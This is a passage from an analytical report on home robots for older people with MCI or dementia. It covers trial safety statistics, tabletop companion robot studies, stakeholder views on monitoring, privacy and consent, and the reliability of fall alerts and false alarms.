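MoveCare's robots did not collide with any resident or damage any furniture. Luperto and colleagues report that "no incident or major failure" occurred, evidently meaning nothing serious, since three robots broke down and had to be replaced, and one man had a very bad night. The result is encouraging, but ten homes are too few to show that serious incidents are rare.

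Dividing 3 by the time without an incident, as for hours of robot use, also gives the 95 per cent limit for home-weeks. If serious incidents happen at random at an average rate of λ per home per week, the chance of seeing none in T home-weeks is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λ ≈ 3/T. For ten homes over ten weeks, T is 100, so

3 / 100 = 0.03 per home-week

0.03 × 52 ≈ 1.6 per home per year

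A trial of this size could therefore have no serious incidents even if the true rate were about three per 100 home-weeks, or roughly one and a half a year in John's house. With MoveCare's 132 weeks, that upper limit falls to about 1.2 a year. The true rate may well be much lower, but the trial cannot show that.

The limit also holds only if John's robot moves as little as MoveCare's did. Those robots spent 98 per cent of their time at their charging stations and each travelled about 105 metres a week. If John's robot made five 50-metre rounds a day, it would travel 1,750 metres a week, nearly 17 times as far. If the risk rises with distance, as it probably does for collisions and trips, the same record would rule out only rates above about 20 serious incidents a year.

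Homes also differ from one another. Suppose some have a feature, such as a loose rug or a dark step, that makes a serious incident almost certain within ten weeks. Ten homes without an incident would still be compatible with a share of such homes as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If about one home in four were dangerous in this way, a trial of ten homes could still miss all the dangerous ones by chance. MoveCare made this danger less likely in its trial homes by excluding rugs and stairs, but John's house may have both.

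Researchers would need 30 home-years without a serious incident, or about 156 homes for ten weeks each, to bring the limit down to one per home every ten years. They would have to include people with MCI and dementia, let the caregivers go out as usual, and use the robot that families would get. If that robot walks, researchers could not use years of safe driving by wheeled robots to estimate how often it falls.

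## Tabletop robots left with people who have memory problems

MoveCare's researchers left their robots with people whose memory was good, but other teams have left small tabletop robots with people who have MCI or dementia, some of whom live alone. These robots can't fall on anyone or fetch anything, but the studies show how people with memory problems use a machine when no staff are there to explain it.

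### Sixteen weeks with RoBoHoN

Sharp's RoBoHoN is a humanoid robot about 20 centimetres tall that weighs 400 grams. It greets people, sings, gives the weather and answers simple questions with prepared replies. *A Conversational Robot for Cognitively Impaired Older People Who Live Alone* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2025) reports on 11 patients from two memory clinics in Osaka, Japan, who were lent the robot for 16 weeks. All lived alone, at home or in private rooms in housing for older people.

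Nine people completed the study. Six had mild Alzheimer's dementia, two had MCI, and one had late-onset psychosis with memory and thinking problems comparable to MCI. Two others gave up after three months. One, an 88-year-old woman with dementia, said she had no time to play with the robot. The other, an 81-year-old woman with MCI, was frustrated because it kept interrupting her video calls with her family. Such interruptions would be a serious fault in John's house, where a video call may be Brian's only way of checking on him.

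The nine people gave RoBoHoN an average usability score of 81.7 out of 100, which leaves out the two people who disliked the robot enough to drop out. MoveCare's residents rated their system much lower, probably because RoBoHoN's users have much less to do and mostly just talk to it. People with lower memory scores did not clearly find RoBoHoN harder to use, but only eight people had taken the memory test.

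The median loneliness score fell from 37 to 35 and the median depression score from 5 to 3. Neither change was statistically significant. The fall in depression came close (p = 0.053), but Nagata and colleagues tested nine outcomes, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.48. The study had no control group and took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, so people's social lives may have changed for other reasons. The participants were also less lonely than average for older Japanese people at the start, which left less room for improvement. Nagata and colleagues estimate that a proper trial would need about 98 people in each group to detect an effect on loneliness. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports both positive and null results from other studies of companion robots at home.

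Participants made a few phone calls about faults, all to do with the Wi-Fi connection or a flat battery. The paper's results mention home visits for repairs, but its discussion describes every problem as minor enough to resolve by phone. Some people with memory problems managed to ask for help, but others may have forgotten about a robot that had stopped working, and a count of phone calls would miss them.

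Nobody reported any harm. Nine people for 16 weeks is 144 home-weeks, so by the same calculation as for MoveCare, the absence of reported harm would rule out only rates above about one harmful event per home per year. The evidence also depends on reports from people who may forget what happened and from relatives who were mostly elsewhere.

### CARMEN and a fixed place for the keys

CARMEN is a tabletop robot with a face on a screen and a separate tablet. It teaches people with mild cognitive impairment ways to cope with poor memory. One, called "Routine Places", is to choose a fixed spot for things that often go missing, such as keys (MLO, *Meet CARMEN, a robot that helps people with mild cognitive impairment*, 2024). Others include keeping a calendar and taking notes.

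Keeping an object in one place has a big advantage over having a robot search the house for it. If John always hangs his keys on the same hook, he can find them without a map or an object record, even when the robot is switched off. But he has to remember to use the hook, which gets harder as dementia progresses.

In *CARMEN* (Bouzida, Kubota and colleagues, 2024), researchers left a tabletop robot with three people with mild cognitive impairment for a week each. Two finished the programme. The third had Parkinson's disease, which the researchers had not known beforehand, and completed five of nine sessions, probably because the disease made the tablet and workbook difficult to use. The participants reported trying strategies they had previously avoided, although one already used about three-quarters of the strategies in the programme. The study did not measure whether participants had fewer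 everyday memory lapses, such as losing their keys.

One participant lived with a partner, but the paper does not specify who lived with the other two. The researchers phoned everyone partway through the week. They also left a guide with their contact details and two steps for reconnecting the tablet. CARMEN did most of its processing in the home, so it could keep working if the internet failed.

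One participant saw little difference between CARMEN and their doctors, except that the robot ran on electricity. This favorable comparison suggests that the participant might believe the robot even if it were wrong. Bouzida and colleagues used scripted lessons, and they warn that a language model could give people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) false information.

### Co-STAR and the person who presses start

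*Co-STAR* is a more demanding test because all nine participants had dementia. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) left each of them a small robot in a box, with a tablet and microphone, for a week. The robot led half-hour sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, which uses conversation, pictures and puzzles to exercise memory and language. All of them could give informed consent. Five lived alone, three with a partner and one with a son.

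The researchers asked for one session a day. Participants completed 31 sessions in 63 days of use, about half the number requested. One man did three on his first day, and participants did sessions on only 26 of the 63 days (41 per cent). Unlike extra doses of medicine, extra therapy sessions on a good day may make up for missed ones.

Sessions were missed most often because no caregiver was available (10 sessions). Technical failures accounted for eight missed sessions, loss of interest for seven, trouble with the tablet for six and other commitments for another six. One woman could not make the swiping movement that unlocked the tablet. The man who did three sessions on the first day later unplugged the system, which left it unusable for two days.

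A caregiver was present at 16 of the 31 sessions. That same man, who lived with his partner but did not need her help, completed eight of the other 15. The five people who lived alone therefore completed only seven sessions without a caregiver, out of the 35 the researchers had asked for. Some of those seven may still have involved help, because the lead researcher assisted with first sessions where possible. A 94-year-old woman completed five sessions, but her daughter operated the system every time. A 98-year-old man completed none because his children visited only occasionally.

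Six of the nine participants rated the robot's usability, giving an average score of 80.8. The other three were the man who never used the robot, a man who completed only one session because of Wi-Fi problems, and a woman who lost interest. Their scores would probably have lowered the average.

Akinrintoyo and Salomons think the results suggest that a robot can deliver therapy at home about as regularly as human caregivers do. That reading is reasonable for families who want help with the therapy, but the seven sessions are more relevant than the 31 for someone like John, whose caregiver is out.

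### Help from people the studies did not count

Some RoBoHoN users who lived alone still had help. Relatives sometimes left handwritten notes beside the robot, and Nagata and colleagues think caregivers probably gave other help without telling the researchers. One caregiver said the robot had stopped responding and its reset button was hard to find.

The same robot appears in *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026), which follows five women aged 85 to 90 with MCI or late-onset psychosis. All lived alone and mostly used the robot by themselves, with occasional help from relatives and the research team. Four wanted to keep it afterwards. This is encouraging evidence that a simple robot can last in such a home, but it doesn't show that the robot can do so without support.

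A trial in Hong Kong had much more organised support. Its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Presence of Humanoid Robot With Older Adults at Homes*, describes a randomised trial of 60 people who must each live with at least one family caregiver. *A Social Robot in Home Care* (Zhao, Leung and colleagues, 2025) reports results for only 30 people who used the robot, 12 of whom lived alone. The researchers may have relaxed the live-in caregiver rule, but neither document explains the difference. Participants did not need to have memory problems, and the researchers do not appear to have published a comparison with the control group.

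Even so, nine of the 30 participants asked for technical help within six weeks. The team made 18 home visits and 32 phone calls, which is more than five contacts per person if only those nine needed help. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the robot helped people manage their medicines, but they based this on interviews with participants, not on a count of doses taken.

| Study | People | Who else was in the home | How problems reached the researchers |
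|---|---|---|---|
| RoBoHoN, 16 weeks | Nine with MCI, mild dementia or psychosis | Nobody, but relatives helped at times | Phone calls from participants |
| RoBoHoN, 18 months | Five with MCI or psychosis | Nobody, but relatives helped at times | Phone calls and home visits when needed |
| CARMEN, one week | Three with MCI | A partner in one home, others not stated | Phone call from researchers, contact details in a guide |
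| Co-STAR, one week | Nine with dementia | A partner or son in four homes | Session logs, interviews and caregiver questionnaires, no helpline mentioned |
| Hong Kong, six weeks | 30 older people, no diagnosis required | A partner or other family in 18 homes | Hotline and weekly contact from trained helpers |

### Who speaks first

None of these studies tested whether people remembered what the robot was for, though some robots depended on this more than others. Co-STAR did nothing until somebody unlocked the tablet and pressed start, so a person who forgot about it missed the session. In an earlier trial, researchers programmed RoBoHoN to say good morning and to sing or dance at random moments. A robot that speaks first reminds people that it is there, but it may also speak during a phone call.

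Speech errors were common even in these simple conversations. Six of the people interviewed about the 16-week study said RoBoHoN sometimes replied slowly or not at all. It also reacted to background noise and worked poorly when the television was on. Its eyes changed colour to show when it was listening, but one participant had trouble timing her speech to match. CARMEN could not understand speech at all, which confused participants who were used to voice assistants.

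Newer language models have not removed these problems. Satake and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, gave eight people with MCI a robot with a language model to use for a week. Delayed replies, turn-taking and privacy were among the main concerns. More flexible conversation also adds a new risk that the robot can contradict what a person believes or remembers, which Nagata and colleagues warn could distress people with psychosis or memory problems.

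People may also explain a fault in ways an engineer would not expect. One woman in the 18-month study had delusions that an animal was persecuting her, and she sometimes blamed it when RoBoHoN answered badly or fell silent. Her delusions did not extend to the robot, but she was unlikely to report a fault to the researchers if she thought the animal had caused it.

### Attachment and what happens when the robot leaves

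Some people became very fond of RoBoHoN. One woman in the 18-month study made a cushion for it, and another kept a cooling pack beside it after it remarked on the heat. An 89-year-old woman in the 16-week study said it was the only thing she could talk to now.

In *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023), Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues studied how 13 older people with cognitive decline reacted when RoBoHoN was taken away after one to four months of use. Twelve said they felt lonely afterwards. Nine of them got used to the robot's absence within a week, but the other three took a month or more. One woman, who lived in a nursing home and already screamed every day, screamed more often after the robot left, especially at night. Her caregiver thought it would be better not to bring it back, in case she had to lose it again.

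Still, none of the 13 regretted having had the robot. A visiting nurse thought that talking to it kept one woman from dwelling on thoughts such as "something is missing, so it must have been stolen". This is one nurse's impression, but it suggests that a robot's company might sometimes ease the kind of suspicion that a wrong answer about a wallet could make worse.

Emotional dependence, which Chinese rules also address, is a practical problem for any household that rents a robot or sends one away for repair. Even a replacement can cause trouble. When researchers swapped one woman's RoBoHoN for an identical-looking one, the count of days since first use went back to zero, which confused her.

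### When the robot can leave the table

Attachment to a larger robot could be physically dangerous. Someone who puts a cooling pack beside a 400-gram robot might try to lift a 30-kilogram one that has fallen over, or stand close to it while it is getting up. Two Co-STAR participants had expected their robot to move around, and one said he would have taken it walking with him. A person who thinks of the robot as a friend may also be slower to step out of its way.

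Users would probably also need more support with a mobile robot. RoBoHoN's users had trouble with Wi-Fi, a battery and a hidden reset button. A mobile robot adds wheels or legs, a map and perhaps hands that can fail.

The tabletop robots' injury record does not apply to a walking robot. If RoBoHoN fell from a 75-centimetre-high table, it would release about 3 joules, roughly an eightieth of the energy of a 30-kilogram robot falling from standing.

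A tabletop robot also affects privacy differently from a mobile one because it stays in one place. People who dislike its camera can turn the robot to the wall or keep it out of the bedroom. Nagata and colleagues, participants and caregivers chose together where to put RoBoHoN. Neither CARMEN nor Co-STAR recorded video. A robot on monitoring rounds takes its camera into every room it searches, and John may not remember agreeing to that.

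## What older people and families say about being monitored

A robot that carries a camera from room to room will see John's lapses as well as where he left his keys. People disagree about whether it should correct him, keep quiet or tell Brian. Researchers have asked caregivers and professionals such questions more often than they have asked people with memory loss.

### When to correct someone and when to call for help

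*Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, August 2026) reports on one-hour video interviews with 14 people about what a home robot should do when someone with dementia becomes disoriented, meaning confused about the time, the place or who people are. Four were family caregivers, three were professional caregivers, and seven were nurses, therapists and other specialists. None of them had dementia, and they had no robot to try.

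Twelve of the 14, including all four family caregivers, were open to the idea. Their suggestions were modest, such as having a robot tell someone who gets up at 3 a.m. that it is dark outside and too early to get up. Eight said disorientation was a particular problem at night, when fewer staff are on duty and the family is away. One professional caregiver thought people might take a correction better from a computer than from a person who corrects them all day.

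However, the caregivers often chose not to correct people, because it could upset them. "Sometimes we tell the truth, sometimes we don't," one said. Akinrintoyo and Salomons conclude that a robot should sometimes reassure or distract the person, or do nothing. This is awkward for a robot meant to answer factual questions. Suppose John, who retired long ago, asks for his keys at three in the morning because he thinks he is late for work. If the robot tells him where they are, it helps him leave the house. "I don't know" would be a lie, and a reminder that he has retired might distress him. A caregiver who knows John can probably judge what to say, but the interviews do not provide a rule a robot could follow.

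Ten of the 14 wanted the robot to involve a caregiver in some cases, such as when it was unsure or the person was at risk. One relative preferred a phone call because the matter might be urgent. Even if the robot never phoned anyone, it would need a record of John's habits to recognise disorientation, because it would have to compare his behaviour with his usual routine and detect repeated questions or meals at odd hours.

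### What people keep from their children

Some older people go to great lengths to keep their caregivers from knowing too much. For *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten pairs, each made up of an older person on a low income and a relative or friend who helped them. They spoke to each pair three times over about three weeks, starting with a 90-minute home visit. All ten older people said their memory or thinking had declined more than is normal with age, but only one had been diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment.

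Most participants arranged their own care and told each helper only what that person needed to know. An 86-year-old woman who used a power wheelchair needed help putting on her trousers every morning. She left her front door unlocked so that a neighbour could come in, and hid this from her son. Another participant left cash, cheques and a note of personal details by the front door so that neighbours running errands to the bank would not have to enter the bedroom.

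A robot on a monitoring round could undo both arrangements. It would go into the bedroom, film the cash and record the neighbour's visit. If the son received its reports, he could know about all of this within a day.

Lee and colleagues advise designers not to assume that full openness helps. They suggest that an AI could first ask a neighbour to do one small task, and only later send distant relatives a short summary. That seems sensible, but it is their own inference. They did not ask participants to imagine using an AI, because doing so might have biased what people said about their current arrangements.

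In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) asked 16 older people who considered themselves healthy, and nine pairs of a person with memory problems and the relative who looked after them, about comic strips featuring a software "bot". In one strip, Veronica goes to the grocery store and leaves her husband Felix at home. He has wandered off before, and when he walks to the front door, the bot locks it and sends her a message. Locking the door might stop Felix from getting lost, but it could trap him in a fire.

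Healthy participants mostly wanted a bot that stayed in the background and followed their instructions. Many did not want one yet, and some feared that accepting help would make dementia more likely. People with memory problems were more willing to have one now. A 69-year-old man said that if he often made mistakes with money, "my children need to know". A 71-year-old woman worried that the bot would "rat you out" if her children asked it about her driving.

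Caregivers wanted the final say over the robot and wanted to choose which relatives heard about the decline of the person they cared for. But some people with memory problems hoped the robot would speak up for them once they could no longer do so themselves. A robot cannot do both when the two disagree, for example when the person wants to go for a walk and the caregiver has told the robot to keep them indoors.

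### Emergencies came first in 2015

There is much more agreement about emergencies. The team behind RAMCIP, a robot later tested under supervision in Lublin, began by asking people what they wanted from it. *Challenges for Service Robots* (Korchut, Szklener and colleagues, 2017) reports on questionnaires collected in Lublin and Barcelona between April and June 2015 from 83 patients (67 with mild cognitive impairment and 16 with Alzheimer's disease), 81 caregivers and 100 clinical staff. Overall, calling for help ranked first among the things they wanted the robot to do.

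| What the robot should do | Patients | Caregivers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for help if something happens | 64% | 79% | 87% |
| Remind the person to take medicine | 51% | 74% | 89% |
| Find lost things | 52% | 43% | 45% |
| Recognise strangers and tell the family about their visits | 40% | 61% | 82% |
| Remind the person to eat and drink | 25% | 54% | 67% |
| Encourage contact with family and friends | 24% | 53% | 62% |

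The percentages are approximate. Some published figures, such as 87.02 per cent of 100 staff, do not correspond to a whole number of people.

Of these functions, only the search for lost things appealed more to patients than to the other two groups. The groups differed most on functions concerning eating, social contact and visitors, which most adults regard as their own business. Korchut and colleagues suggest that people with early dementia find it hard to admit they need reminding about such basic things. That may be true, but many of the patients had only MCI and may not have needed reminding.

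More than 75 per cent of caregivers agreed to leave the person they cared for alone with a robot, although most wanted at least three or four training sessions first. Over 80 per cent of respondents accepted the idea of a robot caregiver, but only about half were ready for one at the time.

### Staying at home under observation

The best argument for monitoring is that without it, an older person may have to move to a care home, or to a more closely supervised part of one. Johnson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies*, interviewed eight residents of two American care facilities, four of them with dementia. All had lived for 9 to 12 months with a radar sensor in the ceiling and a pendant that detected falls. One woman said the technology gave her "the freedom to age in place". A man with a progressive illness valued it because he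 could stay in his room as he got sicker.

The home visits by Lee and colleagues strengthen this argument. Many participants appeared independent but skipped meals, put off bathing and cancelled medical appointments. Some walked along narrow paths between piles of belongings. They did not ask for help with any of this, and their caregivers did not bring it up. A single fall might have forced them out of the homes they were trying to keep. A robot able to move along those paths might have helped them stay by drawing attention to the piles before a fall.

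The argument against monitoring is that it gives relatives power over the person being monitored. Löbe and Petersen (2025), in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, interviewed 12 people with dementia, most in the early stages, and 15 family caregivers in Germany. They used comic strips to explain three devices, including a bracelet that reports the wearer's location. One man with dementia expected that a wearer who kept going somewhere forbidden would "certainly be reproached afterwards".

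Even ordinary behaviour can reveal a decline. *In-Home Monitoring Technology for Aging in Place* (Kim, Bian and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment in which people with mild cognitive impairment spent longer looking into the fridge and cupboards than healthy people did. John's robot could hold a dated list of every time he asked for his keys, which would be more telling. Brian might take a longer list as evidence that John can no longer live at home, even though the robot was meant to help him stay there.

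Accurate records can give the wrong impression. Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, interviewed 12 relatives who lived apart from an older family member, and two older people. Then, for three months, they sent one woman and her son a daily AI-written summary of data from her watch and home sensors. She had been willing to share anything in the summaries beforehand, but one described her as having "remained mostly sedentary" and listed her movements around the kitchen. Each statement was correct, but she would rather it had mentioned walking the dog, and she worried that her son would think she never went out.

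She also feared her heart-rate readings would alarm him, but they did not. Much of her discomfort came from not knowing what he thought of the summaries. A home robot could give an even more one-sided picture, because it sees John only indoors and he speaks to it mostly when he has lost something.

### Where patients and caregivers disagree

People with dementia in the German interviews generally rated privacy highly, and some would have accepted less safety to keep it. Many caregivers would have given up some of the person's privacy for greater safety. In the 2015 survey, caregivers also cared more than patients about having the robot listen continuously for commands. They rated this 1.42 on average, compared with 2.03 among patients, on a scale from 1 (very important) to 5 (very unimportant).

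Views also differed within each group. Some of the Germans with dementia preferred to rely on other people because they were afraid of having an accident alone. Many of the adult children in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, all of them only children, thought a parent's wishes should come first. One compared constant monitoring to boarding school, while another saw no need for privacy between relatives.

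Cameras bother caregivers too. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a man who had put a camera in his mother's room felt uncomfortable when he saw her changing clothes. One interviewee in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (2025) said that families wanted cameras removed from independent-living apartments, although some people would accept a robot that recorded sound.

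Keeping the pictures inside the robot would not remove this objection. Löbe and Petersen also described a camera that detects negative emotions and alerts a caregiver without sending images or sound. Most interviewees still saw it as an invasion of privacy. John might feel the same about a robot in his bedroom doorway, even if Brian never saw the pictures.

### Opinions of machines people had not lived with

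Most of these people were judging an idea, and only a few had lived with any kind of monitoring.

| Study | People | What their opinions were based on |
|---|---|---|
| Akinrintoyo and Salomons | 14 caregivers and professionals | Experience of dementia care, no robot |
| Lee and colleagues | Ten older people and ten caregivers | Their own care arrangements, no AI |
| Chang and colleagues | 25 older people and nine caregivers | Comic strips |
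| Korchut and colleagues | 83 patients, 81 caregivers, 100 staff | The concept of a robot |
| Löbe and Petersen | 12 people with dementia and 15 caregivers | Comic strips |
| Johnson and colleagues | Eight care-facility residents | 9 to 12 months with fall sensors |
| Li and colleagues | One mother and her son | Three months of daily summaries |

Experience with monitoring can make people more or less accepting of it. The mother in the summary study became more worried about sharing. One care-facility resident at first disliked the fall sensor because "it has no heart" and was "always looking at you", but later valued it for keeping her safe.

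Wording also affects how people respond. When Chang and colleagues tried out their comic strips, people with memory problems reacted badly to the terms "AI" and "agent" but were more open to the same stories about a "bot". A difference of a few percentage points in any survey of this kind may therefore not mean much. The 75 per cent of caregivers who would leave someone alone with a robot were presumably imagining one that worked, but MoveCare's robots lost their position every 31 metres.

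The care-facility residents had experience of being monitored, but by a fixed ceiling sensor and with staff in the building. One man said an alert was useful only if it brought "a human". He approved of the sensor, but he might not approve of a robot that films him while his caregiver is an hour away.

*Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a trial with a robot that moved around and took photographs, though it was meant to remind families about their routines, not to help people with dementia. Some participants found it intrusive, even though the researchers told families when it would take a picture, agreed with them where it could go and gave them privacy switches.

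### Consent from someone who may forget giving it

Capacity to consent is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it is made. John may therefore have capacity for one decision about the robot and lack it for another. He might understand that the robot will look for his keys, yet be unable to weigh up what could happen to months of stored pictures of his bedroom. Somebody should ask him separately about having the robot in the house, letting it film in each room, keeping the pictures and showing them to Brian or anyone else, because agreeing to the first does not mean he agrees to the rest.

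Caregivers told Akinrintoyo and Salomons that disorientation comes and goes, and that agitation often increases in the late afternoon and evening. Brian would do best to raise the subject when John is at his clearest, but the robot may also film in the evening, when John no longer understands why it is there.

A single signature is not enough to establish consent. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) describes consent as rarely a one-time event, and the right to refuse, pause or mute a device as part of privacy. Lee and colleagues explained their study during recruitment, before participants signed the consent form, and again before each of the three interviews.

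A robot that explained its monitoring on each of five daily rounds would give 35 explanations a week, which would be tiring to hear. A short announcement before each round, a question at the bedroom door and a proper conversation with a person every few weeks might be more practical. A resident quoted in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) wanted a brief explanation of why the robot was there. An announcement is only a reminder, though, and a resident who has forgotten about the camera and says "yes, come in" out of politeness has not consented to being filmed.

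He also has to be able to say no, and this has a cost. In the earlier example, where John moves his keys 0.25 times an hour, the record has a 47 per cent chance of being right at the end of a three-hour gap between rounds. If he refuses one round, the gap becomes six hours and the chance falls to

e^(−0.25 × 6) ≈ 0.22

For lost keys, that is a small price, and it should be John's choice whether to pay it.

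People with dementia may refuse monitoring without saying so. John might shut the bedroom door, hang a towel over the camera or unplug the charger. He could have other reasons, but it is safer to treat these actions as a refusal until someone has asked him. Johnson and colleagues took a similar approach when interviewing residents with dementia. They judged whether each resident could make an informed decision and, where necessary, sought consent from a relative or the person with medical power of attorney. Even with consent, they watched for signs of distress and postponed the interview if they saw any.

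A robot could likewise leave the room, stop recording and tell Brian that John had objected. To recognise distress in John's face, it would have to watch him even more closely, with the kind of camera that most of the German interviewees disliked. A robot that responded to the word "no", a closed door or a switch would be simpler and less intrusive.

John could also write down his wishes in advance. One woman of 70 told Chang and colleagues that she wanted the bot included in her legal paperwork while she could still decide, as with a will. John could specify which rooms the robot may film, who may see the pictures and whether it may enter the bathroom if he calls for help. This has the great advantage of recording his own wishes rather than Brian's guess. But he would be deciding for a stage of illness he has not yet experienced, and about a robot whose software will change.

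Suppose an older man agrees in writing to let a robot film him, and two years later shouts at it to get out. For routine rounds, his later refusal should probably count for more, because he is the one who is frightened and the loss from skipping them is a few mislaid objects. If he is lying on the floor, the case for following his written agreement is much stronger.

If John can no longer decide, someone else will have to. In the Co-STAR trial, Akinrintoyo and Salomons used a spouse's or partner's consent to support, not replace, the consent of the person with dementia. Brian's position is more difficult because the robot would make it easier for him to go out. He should try to work out what John would have chosen, which may differ from what would reassure Brian himself.

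### Visitors who never agreed

Monitoring will also capture neighbours, nurses and grandchildren. Older people in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (2025) worried about who else in the home the sensors would monitor. One caregiver in *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* complained that a camera installed for a father with mild cognitive impairment recorded the whole family in the living room. Relatives interviewed for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* did not want the robot to have information about the family, even for small talk.

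John cannot consent for these people, and he may forget to warn them. A notice by the front door would help, whatever data-protection law requires, but a home nurse can hardly leave after reading it. The robot could stop filming when it sees an unfamiliar face, but it would have to film and analyse the face first. Staff in the 2015 survey very much wanted the robot to recognise strangers and tell the family, which would mean filming and analysing every visitor's face. It would also mean telling the 86-year-old woman's son about the neighbour who helps her dress.

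If the robot stayed at its charger with its camera covered during fixed hours, visitors' privacy at those times would not depend on John's memory or on a record of anyone's face. This would protect a neighbour who comes at eight every morning, but not a friend who drops in unannounced.

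## Supervising from a distance: alerts, operators, cameras and security

If the robot stays at its charger with its camera covered while a neighbour visits, it cannot see John fall. Brian, at work, can respond only to what the robot detects and sends him. He also depends on the robot's battery, the internet connection and his own phone, any of which may fail.

### From a fall to a neighbour at the door

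Suppose John trips in the hall while the robot is charging in the kitchen. The robot has to detect the fall, assess whether it is serious and send an alert. Someone then has to read the alert, work out what happened, and go to the house or send help.

Noticing the fall may take the longest. If the robot relies on its cameras and makes a monitoring round every hour, John will lie on the floor for 30 minutes on average before it finds him. A sensor on his wrist could report the fall at once, but he would have to remember to wear it. Microphone systems can misidentify sounds, as one did at midnight in the MoveCare trial.

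Next, the robot could ask John whether he needs help and wait a minute for an answer. If Brian misses two calls over the next five minutes, the robot could try a neighbour, who might take ten minutes to arrive with a key. The average wait is then

30 + 1 + 5 + 10 = 46 minutes

With a working wrist sensor, the wait would be about 16 minutes. These times are illustrative because MoveCare had no emergencies to measure. An hour or more on the floor can cause dehydration, pressure injuries and muscle damage, even without a broken bone.

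| Step | What can go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fall | John is behind a door, or the robot is charging | A worn sensor as well as cameras |
| Decide whether to alert | John says he is fine when he is not | A second check a few minutes later |
| Send the alert | The Wi-Fi or the power is off | A mobile connection and a warning when contact stops |
| Reach a person | Brian is in a meeting | A second and third contact |
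| Understand the scene | The picture is dark, blurred or blocked | A two-way call and a recent picture |
| Send help | Nobody nearby has a key | A key safe or a neighbour with a key |

Families should not assume that a home humanoid does any of this. 1X's *NEO* product page lists two cameras, four microphones and an app for monitoring the robot, but no fall detection or emergency alert. According to Jang and colleagues, NEO recognises when someone is addressing it and responds only when appropriate. That should stop it from interrupting conversations, but it might also ignore a groan or a shout for someone else. Yet one of 1X's publicity pictures, reproduced in heise online's *Humanoid robot Neo to help in households from 2026*, shows NEO with an older man.

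### An empty battery, a lost connection and a missed call

NEO runs for four hours on a full charge, according to 1X, and plugs itself in when it needs more. This looks sufficient for a three-hour absence. But if it kept 30 per cent of its charge in reserve for emergencies, as Hobbit had to, it would have

4 × 0.7 = 2.8 hours

of ordinary use, or 12 minutes less than John needs. If it had already spent the morning on laundry, it would have less still. The advertised quick charge takes six minutes for each hour of use, so a short stop at the charger would solve the problem if the robot reached it. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) state that the published specifications are a general illustration and not a warranty, so a family should time the battery itself before relying on it.

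A lost connection is harder to notice because Brian's phone shows nothing, just as it does when all is well. The usual remedy is for the robot to send a short message every few minutes and for a service outside the home to warn Brian when the messages stop. If the robot sends a message every five minutes and the service waits until three are missed, Brian learns of the failure after about 15 minutes. NEO has 5G as well as Wi-Fi, so it might stay connected if the router failed, provided it had a mobile subscription and a signal.

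Brian may also simply not answer. In an illustrative calculation, suppose that the robot finds John 76 per cent of the time, as MoveCare's robots found their residents, and recognises 95 per cent of the falls it sees. The connection works 98 per cent of the time and Brian answers 80 per cent of the time. The chance that a fall leads to a conversation with Brian is

0.76 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80 ≈ 0.57

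Perfect recognition of falls would raise this only to 60 per cent. A second contact who answered 80 per cent of the calls Brian missed would raise it to 68 per cent, and adding a phone number costs nothing. Requiring the robot to call someone if it cannot find John within two minutes would help even more when a worn sensor has already reported a fall.

The calculation treats the failures as independent, though one event can cause several. A power cut could darken the hall, contribute to John's fall, switch off the router and stop the robot from charging. John should therefore have another way to call for help, such as an alarm pendant with its own battery and mobile connection. The pendant does not replace automatic detection, because someone with dementia may forget to press it.

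### Why most alerts would be false

An alert system can detect nearly every fall and still be wrong most of the time, because falls are rare. Suppose that John falls twice a year, the robot catches 95 per cent of his falls, and it raises one false alarm a week. The share of alerts that are real is

(2 × 0.95) / (2 × 0.95 + 52) = 1.9 / 53.9 ≈ 0.035

Only about 3.5 per cent of alerts would follow a real fall, or about 27 false alarms for each real one. After that many false alarms, Brian might well finish his meeting before looking at his phone.

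If the robot watches only while Brian is out, real and false alerts become rarer by the same proportion, so the percentage of alerts that are real stays the same. Brian is away for 780 hours a year, about 13 per cent of John's waking hours. If John's falls were spread evenly over the time he is awake, the robot would send a real alert about once every four years. A family could use the system for years without learning whether it works in an emergency, unless they tested it, for instance by having a healthy relative lie on the hall floor once a month.

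A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more falls. If the robot caught 80 per cent of falls and raised one false alarm a month, about 12 per cent of alerts would be real. It would miss a fall every two and a half years on average, compared with one every ten years if it caught 95 per cent.

Asking John first could work better. Suppose he cancels nine out of ten false alarms but also cancels the alert after one real fall in ten. Brian would then receive about seven alerts a year, a quarter of them real. The result depends heavily on John's condition. If dementia or embarrassment led him to say he was fine after three real falls in ten, about a third of his falls would go unreported, including those the robot failed to detect.

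If the system also sent a lost-connection warning every two weeks, the share of real falls among all messages would drop to 2.4 per cent. Giving these warnings a different sound would help Brian tell a router fault from a possible fall without opening the app.

A monitoring centre could take the alerts instead and call Brian only when something was wrong. With 100 homes like John's, it would receive about 15 alerts a day. If each took ten minutes, one operator would be busy for roughly a tenth of the time, so about one alert in ten would arrive while the operator was dealing with another. A regional power cut would be much worse, because dozens of homes could lose contact at once. John would also lose privacy, because if operators checked each alert by camera, a stranger would look into his home about 54 times a year, including 52 times when nothing was wrong.

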